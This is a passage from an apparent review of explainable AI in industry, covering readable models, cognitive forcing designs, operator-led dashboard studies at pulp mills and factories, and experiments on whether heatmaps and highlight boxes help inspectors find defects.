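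The maze experiments partly weaken this argument, because a good explanation can take less time than the work it replaces. The Boxberg dashboard, for example, lists alarms that operators would otherwise search for by hand. But accepting the alert without checking it is quicker still. Operators have far more at stake than 50 cents, which should encourage them to check, but higher stakes do not give them more time. The argument therefore applies most to explanations that give operators more to read in an emergency, and least to those that shorten a search they must do anyway.

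### Models simple enough to read

Rudin's alternative is to replace the black box with a model that people can read directly. A made-up model for the pump might fit on a card:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Vibration above 6 mm/s | 2 |
| Inlet pressure below 1.5 bar | 2 |
| Bearing above 75°C | 1 |
| **Alert at** | **3 or more** |

The card is the whole model, so it needs no separate explanation that could be wrong. An operator can also see what the model leaves out, such as this morning's maintenance, and allow for it. By contrast, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges who use it do not know this.

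Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. When the data stayed the same, the algorithms varied in performance by no more than 1 per cent. Being able to read the results helped the team find mistakes in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

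This argument is most convincing for data that already consist of meaningful quantities, such as pressure or age. A model that inspects circuit boards could not work from three rules about pixels. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images, although some of its workings can be made easier to follow. Small differences in accuracy can also matter. If a readable model is right 94 per cent of the time and a black box 95 per cent, the readable model makes 100 more errors in every 10,000 decisions, and its users have to make up the difference.

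Sceptics also disagree about the value of readable models. The card shows exactly why there was an alert, but not whether the pump is failing, so it does not pass Fok and Weld's test. They report that studies have found no significant difference between the decisions people make with readable models and those they make with black-box models with explanations. The stronger case for readable models is that engineers can find faults in the models before anyone relies on them.

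### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to change when people see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before they accept advice. In one, people made their own decision first and could then change it. In another, they had to click to see the AI's suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it.

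The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient they thought had the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. The table shows how well participants identified it.

| | No AI | Explained advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
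| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. No group saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the explanations rather than the advice itself.

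The designs also brought no overall gain. Judging from the figures, people using them picked the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw its advice immediately. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, then at the same rates people would decide correctly 65 per cent of the time with the forcing designs and 69 per cent with immediate advice. Forcing people to think may therefore be worthwhile only when the AI is often wrong or its errors are especially serious.

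Participants who trusted and liked a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. On average, participants rated the forcing designs, which helped them, as more complex and slightly lower for trust and preference, but the differences in trust and preference were not statistically significant. A factory that chose its dashboard by popularity could easily pick one with which operators catch fewer errors.

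A maintenance technician could write down a diagnosis before opening the AI's, much as people using evaluative AI start from their own hypotheses. This works less well for alerts, because an operator cannot judge a problem before the alert reveals it. The dashboard could still show the alert and the trends first and hold back the suggested cause. A 30-second wait would be unworkable for an inspector who has ten seconds per board.

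### Adjusting the system instead of reading about it

People often learn to use a machine by trying its controls. In *Actionable AI*, Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works for a black box. In their computer game, an AI balanced a pole on a cart by moving the cart from side to side. Pairs of players had to steer the cart past a series of gates. One player could see the gates, and the other could move and resize two circles that influenced the cart, but nobody told either player what the circles did.

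After half an hour, 14 of the 22 pairs were passing more than one gate in a row on average, which counted as a good level. Of the 22 people who controlled the circles, 20 had gained a working understanding, but it was sometimes wrong. Several thought that the circles pushed the cart away, when they actually attracted it. The attraction tipped the pole, and the AI then drove the cart in the opposite direction to restore the balance. Players could win the game with the wrong theory, but in a plant, a theory that works in normal operation could fail in an upset, when the operator most needs it.

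The players also lost many times while they learned, which would be unacceptable with a live reactor. It would be safer to let people adjust the software and test the changes on past data. For example, a technician could lower the limit for pump alerts and immediately see that the change would have produced 60 more false alarms last year and early warning of two more failures. The technician would learn something about the system's errors that a list of sensor weights does not show. Boulard and colleagues did not compare their players with a group that received explanations, and they recommend using such controls alongside explanations, not instead of them.

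## What operators ask for, and how far their wishes should guide design

Designers choosing between explanations, adjustable limits and plain alerts can ask operators which they want. Many researchers think designers should build dashboards from the answers. But operators may ask for features that don't improve their decisions and overlook ones that would.

The developers of an AI for a large car factory did not ask about explanations. The factory stores car bodies between the paint shop and final assembly in a buffer of up to 27 lines, each holding up to 15 bodies, and a supervisor chooses which body goes next. The order matters because several complicated cars in a row can stop the whole assembly line. Supervisors follow rules of thumb but can apply only a few at once. The developers trained the AI in a simulation, penalising it for breaking the rules and rewarding it for the number of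 cars produced. In simulated comparisons with the supervisors' past decisions, the AI raised productivity significantly. But in the factory, supervisors tended to reject recommendations that differed much from their own choices.

The AI could have helped most when its recommendation differed from the supervisor's choice, since a matching recommendation changes nothing. The developers thought supervisors did not follow these recommendations because they came without reasons. If a supervisor follows unexplained advice and the line stops, they can't give managers any reason beyond the recommendation itself. This is plausible, but the developers based it on conversations at the factory and did not test whether supervisors would follow explained recommendations more often.

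### Control rooms at a copper mine and a paper mill

Researchers in the EXPLAIN project started with the users, visiting plants before they built a dashboard. They then tested it with eight control-room operators from a copper mine and six from a paper mill (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). At the mine, a model forecast how much copper the plant would recover by flotation, in which bubbles lift copper minerals out of ground ore. At the mill, another model forecast the Kappa value, which measures how much lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres, is left in the pulp.

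The dashboard showed the forecast, the accuracy of earlier forecasts, the sensor trends and a feature attribution. The attribution helped operators decide which sensors to check first, but most did not understand it at first glance. Operators who knew little about AI took a high weight to mean that the sensor would cause a change in the forecast variable. Operators at the mill therefore wondered why Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa, since a variable cannot cause itself. A model naturally uses the current value as the starting point for its forecast. At the mine, the inputs also included an encoded day of the month, which operators never use in their work.

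Other misunderstandings could be more dangerous. Most operators thought the model adjusted the important inputs by itself to improve the results, probably because their plants already have automatic controls that work similarly. An operator who believes this might wait for the software to correct a problem it can only predict. Some also mistook the bands showing past accuracy for the range in which copper recovery or Kappa should stay. Even after the researchers corrected them, operators generally did not use the bands to judge a forecast.

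Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, report a test from the same sessions that depended less on opinions. They covered a forecast with a piece of paper and asked operators to predict it from the explanations. Only 4 of 13 operators used the explanations. The others worked out where the process was heading from the sensors they check every day. All eight operators from the mine struggled to find what they needed, and the researchers learned only after a series of follow-up questions that the dashboard lacked the sensors these operators normally check.

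The result may mean that the explanations were poor, or that the operators already had a method they preferred. A correct prediction would not have been conclusive either, because someone who judges the process well will match a good forecast without understanding the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the hidden forecasts between right and wrong ones, since an operator who understands the model should also predict its mistakes.

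### Past cases and what-if questions at pulp mills

For a later prototype, Zhang and colleagues interviewed and observed ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When Kappa drifts, the operators first plot related variables over up to the last eight hours and look for one that has changed. If that doesn't explain the drift, they search for a similar situation weeks, months or a year earlier and see what worked then.

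The prototype works the same way. It finds the five most similar past situations in which Kappa was within a target range, such as 27 to 32. These are closer to case-based explanations, although the researchers call them counterfactuals. A feature attribution appears beside them.

Five operators tried it. Four said the two explanations together best helped them understand the forecast, and three said the past cases alone best helped them find an adjustment. When the researchers watched them work, however, some relied mainly on the past cases. Operators were dissatisfied when a past case did not closely match the current readings. They also wanted more information about the past cases, such as when they happened, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what else was affecting the process.

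All five operators rated their understanding of the feature attribution six out of seven, although most operators in the earlier study had not understood theirs at first glance. The new display used simple bars, and the researchers introduced it before asking questions. The prototype also gave some sensors the wrong names. The researchers had told the operators to treat it as a mock-up, but the errors still make it hard to know what the operators understood from the sensor ranking.

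Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, let pulp-mill operators help design the screen. They interviewed five operators, held workshops with six and tested the result with three. In the workshops, operators could alter or discard printed designs. They rejected competitive scoring, and one said they all worked towards the same goal. They also doubted that they would keep rating forecasts if only the AI benefited.

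The operators preferred a graph that would let them ask "what if?". They would drag in a planned action, such as cooking the pulp harder, or an outside condition, such as damp wood chips, and see the forecast change. These inputs would also give the developers information that the sensors had missed. One operator welcomed the chance to test ideas because "today we guess a lot".

The three evaluators saw a clickable mock-up, so they could not test whether its forecasts would be right. A model trained on past data can easily get what-if questions wrong. Operators cook pulp harder when Kappa is too high, so their records may link hard cooking with high Kappa, even though harder cooking lowers it. A model that learned this link could predict that the correct action would make things worse. The mock-up's forecasts also covered only 90 minutes, while the effects of an adjustment typically take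 several hours to appear. Operators have good reason to want a what-if tool, but an ordinary forecasting model may not be able to provide one.

### Planners and goodwill assessors

Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, surveyed all 11 production planners at a multinational manufacturer's German sites. The survey asked about software that searches for a good production plan, either to repair the plan when a delivery fails to arrive or to plan future jobs each day. Six planners said they would not trust a repaired plan without additional information, and eight said the same of a daily plan.

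The planners mostly wanted to know why the software had chosen a plan. For a repaired plan, all 11 would accept good scores on the relevant measures, together with a description of the plan and the reasons for its scores. Seven wanted to see the best three plans. Eight preferred tables, and two preferred graphs. Nine wanted no more about the search process than would fit in a tooltip, the small box that appears when a user points at something. But eight also asked for a detailed description of the algorithms, perhaps for reference. A questionnaire cannot show whether they would read it.

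The planners may also have undervalued seeing the assumptions behind a plan. Only four wanted the standard display to include them, while eight wanted reasons for any broken constraint. Yet Heider and colleagues warn that the software's assumptions can be wrong because the company's databases are incomplete. For example, a plan might be the best possible only if a certain worker is available, and a planner may know that the worker is on leave. A designer who followed the majority would leave out information that lets planners catch such errors.

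Office staff at BMW assess goodwill requests, in which dealers ask the company to help pay for repairs that the warranty does not cover. A model trained on past decisions recommends what share of the cost to pay. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) first asked 36 assessors, managers, IT specialists and others which kinds of explanation would be useful. The respondents preferred feature attributions, although the researchers had expected them to prefer rules because the company already used a rule-based system.

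In a second survey, 23 people chose between four ways of showing an attribution. The favourite was a short text that listed the main factors for and against a payment and compared the recommendation with the amount requested. Respondents agreed that the explanations increased their trust and would improve their work. The surveys did not test whether decisions improved, which would be difficult because a goodwill payment has no correct amount.

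Haas and colleagues also tested how stable the explanations were. Tiny changes to numbers such as a car's mileage or age altered the five most important factors or their order in about half of the test cases, but seldom altered the top two or three. A text explanation that lists two or three factors would therefore be more dependable than one that lists five, and users could not have discovered this by comparing sample screens.

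### Which explanation for whom

The table below matches roles with questions and explanations. It combines these studies with the Boxberg interviews, the Siemens inspection times and the EXPLAIN Project's guidebook. The times are rough, and the explanations for the vibration analyst and the car-factory supervisor are suggestions that nobody has tested with them.

| Role | Question | Time available | Explanation that fits |
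|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator with an alert | Where is the problem, and has it happened before? | Minutes, or less in an upset | Signals that contributed most, related alarms, a similar case |
| Control-room operator with a forecast | Will quality stay in range, and what should I change? | Minutes to hours | Trends compared with similar past periods |
| Vibration analyst | What is wrong with the machine, and when should we repair it? | Days, if the warning is early | Frequencies behind the alert, the machine's history |
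| Inspector | Which requirement did this item fail, and where? | About ten seconds | Marked area beside a picture of a correct part |
| Production planner | Why this plan, and which constraints does it break? | Much less than replanning by hand | Short table of the best plans, with assumptions and reasons |
| Goodwill assessor | What speaks for and against paying? | Minutes | Short text with two or three main factors |
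| Car-factory supervisor | Why this car and not the one I would choose? | Before the next car must leave | Predicted effect of both choices on the line |

The studies agree that users want a short answer first, stated in terms of their own work. They also agree that operators value comparisons with the past, which pulp-mill operators already make by hand, and that control-room operators and planners expect to keep the final decision.

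Opinions differ most about feature attributions. BMW's staff and the Boxberg operators favoured them, but they confused many operators at the mine and the mill. The inputs may explain the difference. At BMW, the model learned from assessors' decisions, and a car's age, mileage and service history are reasons an assessor would give a colleague, so a list of these factors is easy to follow. At Boxberg, operators could tell from a signal's name which equipment to check. At the pulp mill, operators wanted to know what was changing Kappa, which the weights could not show.

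Preferences for text, tables or graphs also vary with the job. A planner compares a few plans on several measures, which suits a table, while a control-room operator follows values over time, which suits a graph. A survey of one department is therefore a poor basis for choosing a single format for the whole company.

### Advice for the screen

The most common advice is to show an overview and let users open the details. This suits planners who want a tooltip and the power-plant operators in the EXPLAIN Project's guidebook who wanted to open their dashboard only when they needed it.

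Designers should also use the plant's own names and units, but they should not hide an awkward input such as the day of the month. If a forecast depends on the calendar, an engineer should find out why and remove the input if the model works as well without it. Otherwise, designers should label it on the screen in plain words.

A new dashboard should work like the screens that operators already know. At the mine and the mill, operators using the dashboard had to find a sensor, remember its value and scroll to the next one, whereas their control systems let them plot several variables on one chart. According to the guidebook, explanations built into the process display are easier to relate to the plant, but a separate display can reduce confusion. Wherever the forecast appears, the screen should make clear that the software is predicting and not controlling anything.

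Adjustable limits are useful, but while changing a target range for Kappa only affects which past cases an operator sees, changing an alarm limit also affects the next shift, which may assume that no alarm means the machine is healthy. The screen should therefore show who last changed the alarm limit and when. Vibration analysts may particularly value help with setting alarm limits, since the guidebook lists finding the right settings among their main difficulties.

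Reporting a wrong alert or forecast should take seconds. In Hashmati and colleagues' design, an operator selects part of a forecast, marks it as above, below or in line with expectations, and can add a comment for colleagues. According to the guidebook, operators with different experience may label the same situation differently, which is another reason to check reports before training the model on them. Retraining a complex model can take hours or days, and an operator who sees no response in the meantime may stop reporting.

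The guidebook also advises developers to evaluate the model and its explanations separately, because operators often treat them as one thing. An explanation can name the wrong sensor for a correct forecast, or faithfully explain a wrong one. Developers can't tell which problem an operator means from a single "wrong" button, but they could from two buttons marked "wrong forecast" and "reason makes no sense". The model's past accuracy also needs a plain label, such as "8 of the last 10 forecasts were within 2 units", so that operators don't mistake it for a target range.

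### From a wish to a design

Most of this advice comes from very few people. Even if the five pulp-mill operators were a random sample of all such operators, a preference shared by four of them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent. A sample of five is much better for finding faults. If a label confuses one operator in three, there is an 87 per cent chance that it will confuse at least one of five. The discovery that sensors were missing at the mine is therefore more reliable than a handful of operators' ranking of explanations.

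*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) had an even smaller sample of three press-line operators, who handled four simulated faults with unexplained alerts and the same four with explained ones. Apak reports steadier trust and better awareness with explanations, but describes the results only as general patterns. The operators also saw each fault twice, so they could have learned from the first attempt. Apak also observed that operators could react badly even to warnings that seemed correct if these disrupted normal work. This is worth following up because useful warnings often have to disrupt work, and a system that never annoyed operators might be leaving out the most important alerts.

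In most of these studies, the people who built the prototype also presented it. Participants may be polite about a design when its maker is in the room, and they can choose only from the options they are shown. Hashmati and colleagues acknowledge that their own suggestions may have biased the workshops, and recommend starting with sessions in which operators produce the ideas. They also tested their prototype on three operators who had not taken part in the interviews or workshops, and then revised it again. In the first BMW survey, people rated nearly all the explanations useful, which led the researchers to suspect that many did not understand the differences between them.

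Operators' wishes can also conflict with accuracy. In the study at the mine and the mill, Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators may trust a model more if its explanation features the variables they consider essential, even when the model relies on others. A dashboard can safely show those variables as background, but presenting them as the reasons for the forecast would be false and would hide cases where the model ignored something important.

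The larger problem is that nearly all the studies collected ratings and comments instead of measuring outcomes. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such ratings can reveal. The study tested explanations in DashAI, a program that lets people train models without programming, on ten machine-learning novices and ten experts. Participants produced and interpreted three kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, then rated them.

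Between 80 and 100 per cent of participants completed each task, and completion was lowest for SHAP. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy, and 4 for qualities such as completeness and trust. These results show that people could operate the screen and did not find it unpleasant. Experts were more critical of missing detail, which gives the designers something to improve.

The results from Abarca and colleagues don't show that the explanations were accurate or that anyone made a better decision. Participants rated the explanations as accurate, but nobody tested whether they could recognise an inaccurate one. The researchers conclude that explanations improved confidence, but every participant saw explanations, so there was no comparison group. The answers to the trust questions were also not very consistent with each other, with a reliability score of 0.60, below the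 usual minimum of 0.70.

Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than experts did. If the two groups had the same opinion, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence. If the difference is real, the people least able to spot a poor explanation were the most satisfied. Most plant operators are novices in this sense, although their knowledge of the plant may help them notice an implausible reason. Conversely, in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, designs that people found more complex reduced overreliance.

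### When people refuse to use the tool

Supporters of user-led design can reply that a tool people refuse to use improves nothing. In the car factory, for example, supervisors rejected the AI's advice even though the AI had done well in simulation. Whether greater acceptance would help depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the supervisor.

Suppose they disagree on 200 of 1,000 choices. The table shows the net number of choices that improve, compared with the supervisor working alone.

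| Supervisor's response to disagreements | AI better in 140 of 200 | AI better in 80 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects all | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts half at random | +40 | −20 |
| Accepts all | +80 | −40 |

An explanation that merely persuades people would help in the first case but do harm in the second, however much the supervisors liked it. A supervisor who could tell good advice from bad would do better still. In the first case, accepting 120 of the 140 better recommendations and only 20 of the 60 worse ones would improve 120 choices and worsen 20, a net gain of 100.

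Measures other than explanations can also help gain acceptance. Haas and colleagues think that staff at BMW became more open to the model partly because they had helped to design the system. At the car factory, managers could promise not to blame a supervisor who followed a reasonable recommendation that turned out badly. They could also publish the AI's record in past disagreements, although this may not be enough, since none of the 11 planners would trust the software to repair a plan just because it had repaired plans well in the past.

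Users are the best judges of which questions a dashboard should answer and whether its wording makes sense. They are less able to judge whether an explanation improves their decisions, because they rarely see what they would have decided without it. Heider and colleagues accept that a questionnaire cannot show whether explanations improve decisions, and propose building different versions and measuring their effects in real work.

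## Whether highlighted images help inspectors find defects

Visual inspection is well suited to testing how explanations affect decisions, because researchers can know in advance which items are faulty and give only some inspectors an explanation. Senoner and colleagues ran such a test with workers at Siemens, and psychologists in Dresden ran experiments with students who inspected pictures of chocolate. Highlights improved decisions overall in both settings, and the Dresden experiments also measured the effect of misplaced highlights.

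### The Siemens experiment

In the summer of 2021, Senoner and colleagues recruited all 56 people available on one shift at the factory in Zug. Each person inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Everyone saw the AI's quality score, and a random half also saw a heatmap. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference between the groups should come from the heatmap. The workers knew that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often.

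| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | n/a |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | n/a |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | n/a |

Balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher with the heatmap (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0), and the heatmap did not slow the workers down. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone, while 19 of the 26 workers who saw the heatmap did better than the AI.

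Senoner and colleagues' results cover 48 of the 56 workers. Under rules set in advance, they left out six people who ran out of time, one who approved every board, and one heatmap user who did far worse than the rest. Five of the six who ran out of time had only the score, so the heatmap may have helped people keep up. With all 56 workers included, the gain in balanced accuracy was 8.1 points. With only the poorly performing heatmap user put back, the gain was 6.3 points, and the increase in defects found was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that heatmaps improve overall accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help workers find more defects.

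### Less needless overruling

The AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, with three false alarms and two missed defects, so its accuracy *p* was 0.975. The earlier formula, *p*·*f* + (1 − *p*)·*o*, gives the plain accuracy of each group:

score only: 0.975 · 0.935 + 0.025 · 0.864 = 0.933

score and heatmap: 0.975 · 0.986 + 0.025 · 0.969 = 0.986

Over 200 boards, the heatmap added about 10.5 correct decisions per worker. About 9.9 of these, or roughly 95 per cent of the gain in plain accuracy, came from workers overruling the AI less often when it was right. Only 0.5 came from catching more of its errors.

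The published percentages also show which mistakes the workers made. The figures below are rounded averages per worker.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards passed | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| All wrong decisions | 13 | 3 | 5 |

The AI itself passed only two defective boards. The workers who saw only its scores passed five, so they must have approved at least three despite low scores. By overruling the AI, they let faults through as well as wasting good boards.

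A likely reason is that a low score does not show where the problem is, so a worker may search for a few seconds and decide that nothing is wrong. The heatmap gave workers one or two places to compare with the picture of a faultless board. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer quick to check.

Workers with heatmaps also caught more of the AI's errors, but the evidence for this is narrower. They accepted 4 of 130 wrong outputs, compared with 15 of 110 in the other group. The difference is statistically significant, but all 240 decisions concerned the same five boards. Another five errors might be much harder to spot, especially if they were all missed defects.

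It is also unclear how much of the benefit required a heatmap. A worker who followed every score would have made 195 correct decisions, eight more than the average in the score-only group. Telling workers that the AI was right 97.5 per cent of the time might have persuaded them to overrule it less. No group received that information, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of seeing where a defect was from the benefit of learning that the AI was usually right.

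A factory that relied only on workers' opinions would have wrongly concluded that the heatmap made almost no difference. When asked afterwards whether the AI would be useful in their job, the score-only group gave an average rating of 5.27 out of 7 and the heatmap group 5.23. Their trust ratings were also close, at 4.86 and 5.04.

### Laypeople and radiologists

Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with laypeople recruited online. In 2024 they ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. Each cell below gives the result without a heatmap, then with one.

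| | Laypeople, circuit boards | Radiologists, X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 81.4%, 87.6% | 79.1%, 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 66.4%, 77.7% | 90.4%, 90.4% |
| Right outputs followed | 92.9%, 95.2% | 72.4%, 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 65.8%, 79.1% | 57.7%, 50.8% |

The laypeople gained almost as much from the heatmap as the Siemens workers did. A further group with no AI had a balanced accuracy of 72.4 per cent, so the score added nine percentage points and the heatmap another six. Even with the score and the heatmap, laypeople remained well below the AI's 95.6 per cent. A heatmap can show novices where to look, but they may still not recognise that a component is the wrong one.

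With the heatmap, the radiologists followed more of the AI's right outputs but overruled fewer of its wrong ones. This AI was also wrong on five images, but out of only 50, so *p* was 0.90. By the formula, plain accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.790. Following more right outputs added 8.7 percentage points, and overruling fewer wrong ones subtracted 0.7.

The fall in errors caught may be chance, since it again rests on five images and the researchers report no statistical test of it. If the fall is real, it could be because healthy chests differ from each other, while faultless boards of one type all look the same. A worker can compare a coloured patch with the reference picture and dismiss it, but a radiologist has less to compare it with.

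The X-ray AI alone had a plain accuracy of 0.90, higher than both groups. But it found only 71.4 per cent of the X-rays with lesions, while the radiologists found 90.4 per cent. The radiologists were cautious because a missed lesion is more serious than an unnecessary scan. The heatmap still helped them, because it let them clear more healthy patients without missing more lesions.

### The chocolate experiments

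A highlight can be wrong even when the AI's answer is right. The AI might correctly report that a board is faulty while the heatmap colours a sound component. Real systems make this mistake unpredictably, so it is hard to study. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) therefore simulated an AI in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* and chose when it would make each kind of mistake.

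In each of two experiments, 30 people looked at pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each picture, a message showed whether the AI had classified the chocolate as faulty or okay. Participants had only this message in one half of the experiment, while in the other half a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one. They did not know how reliable the messages or boxes were.

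The first experiment used six kinds of fault, some much easier to see than others. People missed or misjudged about 4 per cent of air bubbles and nuts but 45 per cent of fractures. In the second experiment, the only faults were fractures, the picture was evenly lit, and people saw 150 moulds in each half. The table gives the percentage of wrong decisions in the second experiment.

| Situation | Share of moulds | Message only | Message and box |
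|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present, AI reports it, box on the fault | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault present, AI reports it, box misplaced | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault present, AI misses it, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, AI says so, no box | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| No fault, AI reports one, box on sound chocolate | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Because well-placed boxes were by far the most common, errors over all moulds fell from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent, and the average decision time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. The first experiment showed the same pattern with smaller effects. Errors fell from 19.3 to 5.0 per cent with a well-placed box and rose from 17.2 to 27.4 per cent with a misplaced one. Highlights seem to have larger effects, both helpful and harmful, when faults are hard to see.

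### What people did when the box was misplaced

Müller and colleagues recorded where the participants looked. When the box was misplaced, they searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the actual fault in 54 per cent of these trials instead of 75 per cent. Most of them kept searching for a while but stopped too soon. They apparently checked the box, saw sound chocolate, and decided that the AI had made a mistake.

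This is needless overruling rather than overreliance. The AI had correctly reported a fault, and anyone who believed the message without looking at the picture would have been right every time. Fok and Weld warn that people may make this mistake, rejecting a true alert because the reason given for it is bad. A factory therefore could not prevent it just by warning inspectors to trust the AI less.

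Stopping after an empty box is sometimes the right decision. When the AI raised a false alarm, stopping saved people a second per mould and did not increase their errors. But an empty box looks the same whether the alarm is false or the box is in the wrong place. The two were equally common in this experiment, so an empty box meant an even chance that there was a fault elsewhere.

When the AI correctly warned of a fault but put the box in the wrong place, people did about as badly as when it gave no warning. They made errors on 54.1 per cent of the moulds with misplaced boxes and 50.9 per cent of those where the AI missed the fault, which was not a significant difference. Decision times would not have shown the problem, because the time people spent looking at the box roughly made up for their shorter search elsewhere.

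### How many misplaced boxes are too many

The second experiment gives a rough idea of how often boxes could be wrong before they did more harm than good. Among moulds that the AI correctly reports as faulty, a well-placed box prevents 30.8 errors per 100 and a misplaced box causes 24.8. If *m* is the share of boxes that are misplaced, the two effects balance when

(1 − *m*) · 30.8 = *m* · 24.8

which gives *m* = 30.8 / 55.6, or about 55 per cent. By this measure, boxes would reduce missed faults even if almost half of them were in the wrong place. The calculation assumes that people would react to each box as they did in the experiment, where 18 per cent of the boxes on correctly reported faults were misplaced. In practice, inspectors who kept finding empty boxes would probably start to ignore them.

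However, the average can hide a serious risk. Suppose the AI correctly reports 1,000 faulty items but misplaces 100 of the boxes. At the rates in the experiment, inspectors would miss the following numbers of faults.

| | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 items with a well-placed box | 294 | 17 |
| 100 items with a misplaced box | 29 | 54 |
| Total missed | 323 | 71 |

The total number of missed faults falls by more than three quarters, but the number missed among the 100 items almost doubles. This matters if the misplaced boxes mostly affect one kind of fault. For example, a heatmap might regularly colour a shiny connector instead of the hairline crack beside it. Inspectors would then become much worse at finding cracks while the factory's overall figures improved. In this example, the boxes prevent 277 missed faults and cause 25, so they would do more harm than good if missing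 a crack cost more than about eleven times as much as missing another fault.

### Why the two results differ

Highlights helped on average in both the Siemens and Dresden experiments, so the results do not contradict each other. The table compares the Siemens experiment with the second one in Dresden.

| | Siemens | Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48 factory workers | 30 students |
| AI | Real, right on 97.5% of boards | Simulated, right on 80% of moulds |
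| Highlight | Heatmap on every board | Box only when the AI reported a fault |
| Misplaced highlights | Not reported separately | 15 of 85 correctly reported faults |
| Faulty items | 14% | 67% |
| Time allowed | About 10 s per board | 5 s per mould |

The most important difference between the two studies is the kind of error they report. Müller and colleagues planted misplaced boxes and reported the results for them separately. Senoner and colleagues tested real heatmaps and reported how often people caught wrong scores, but not how often a heatmap missed the defect. Few of these heatmaps can have been harmful, because workers who used them passed only two defective boards on average. If a misplaced heatmap misled workers about half the time, as in Dresden, at most three or four of the 28 defective boards can have had a misplaced heatmap.

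The Siemens AI was also much more accurate, but that does not necessarily protect inspectors from mistakes. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on highlights that were usually right, and so made more mistakes when one was wrong. Inspectors who use an excellent AI may therefore be badly prepared for the few highlights it misplaces.

Factory experience might help, since an inspector who knows which components tend to fail has reason to look beyond the coloured area, but experts can still miss problems outside it. Müller and colleagues describe a study of mammography in which computer marks on healthy tissue led readers to overlook cancer elsewhere in the image. They also cite studies with similar results in airport luggage screening and endoscopic surgery.

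The share of faulty items could affect how thoroughly inspectors search. Students who found faults in two thirds of the moulds had good reason to keep searching. In real production, faults are usually far rarer, even than the 14 per cent at Siemens, and an inspector who has seen hundreds of sound boards in a row may search less. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 boards are faulty, and that the AI flags 90 of them but highlights the wrong area on nine of those. If it also flags 198 sound boards, inspectors will see 207 highlights on sound areas, and only 4 per cent of those boards will have a fault elsewhere. Inspectors would learn to treat a highlight with no fault in it as a false alarm, which would make them even more likely to miss the faults on the other nine boards.

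The type of highlight may matter too. A red box marks off one spot with a sharp edge, while a heatmap can show several warm areas of different strength. In research on medical images that Müller and colleagues cite, a full circle around a suspected tumour helped people detect tumours inside it more than a broken circle did, but made them worse at finding tumours outside. A clearer highlight may therefore also make inspectors more likely to miss defects outside it.

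### A review of 68 studies

The Siemens result is better than research on heatmaps would suggest. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and similar highlights for image-recognition software. Of these, 47 included a comparison without highlights. Highlights improved some aspect of performance in 26, made some aspect worse in 14, and made no difference to some aspect in 33. These numbers add up to more than 47 because one study could have several results. They are only a rough guide because they ignore the size of the effects.

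Whether heatmaps helped depended strongly on the task. They often helped people judge the AI, for instance by finding out whether it relied on an irrelevant part of the picture, and particularly when the AI was wrong. When people had to judge the picture itself, as an inspector does, heatmaps seldom helped, and only when the AI was right. They generally did not help medical experts classify images, and did not make experts more accurate at recognising mines in sonar pictures.

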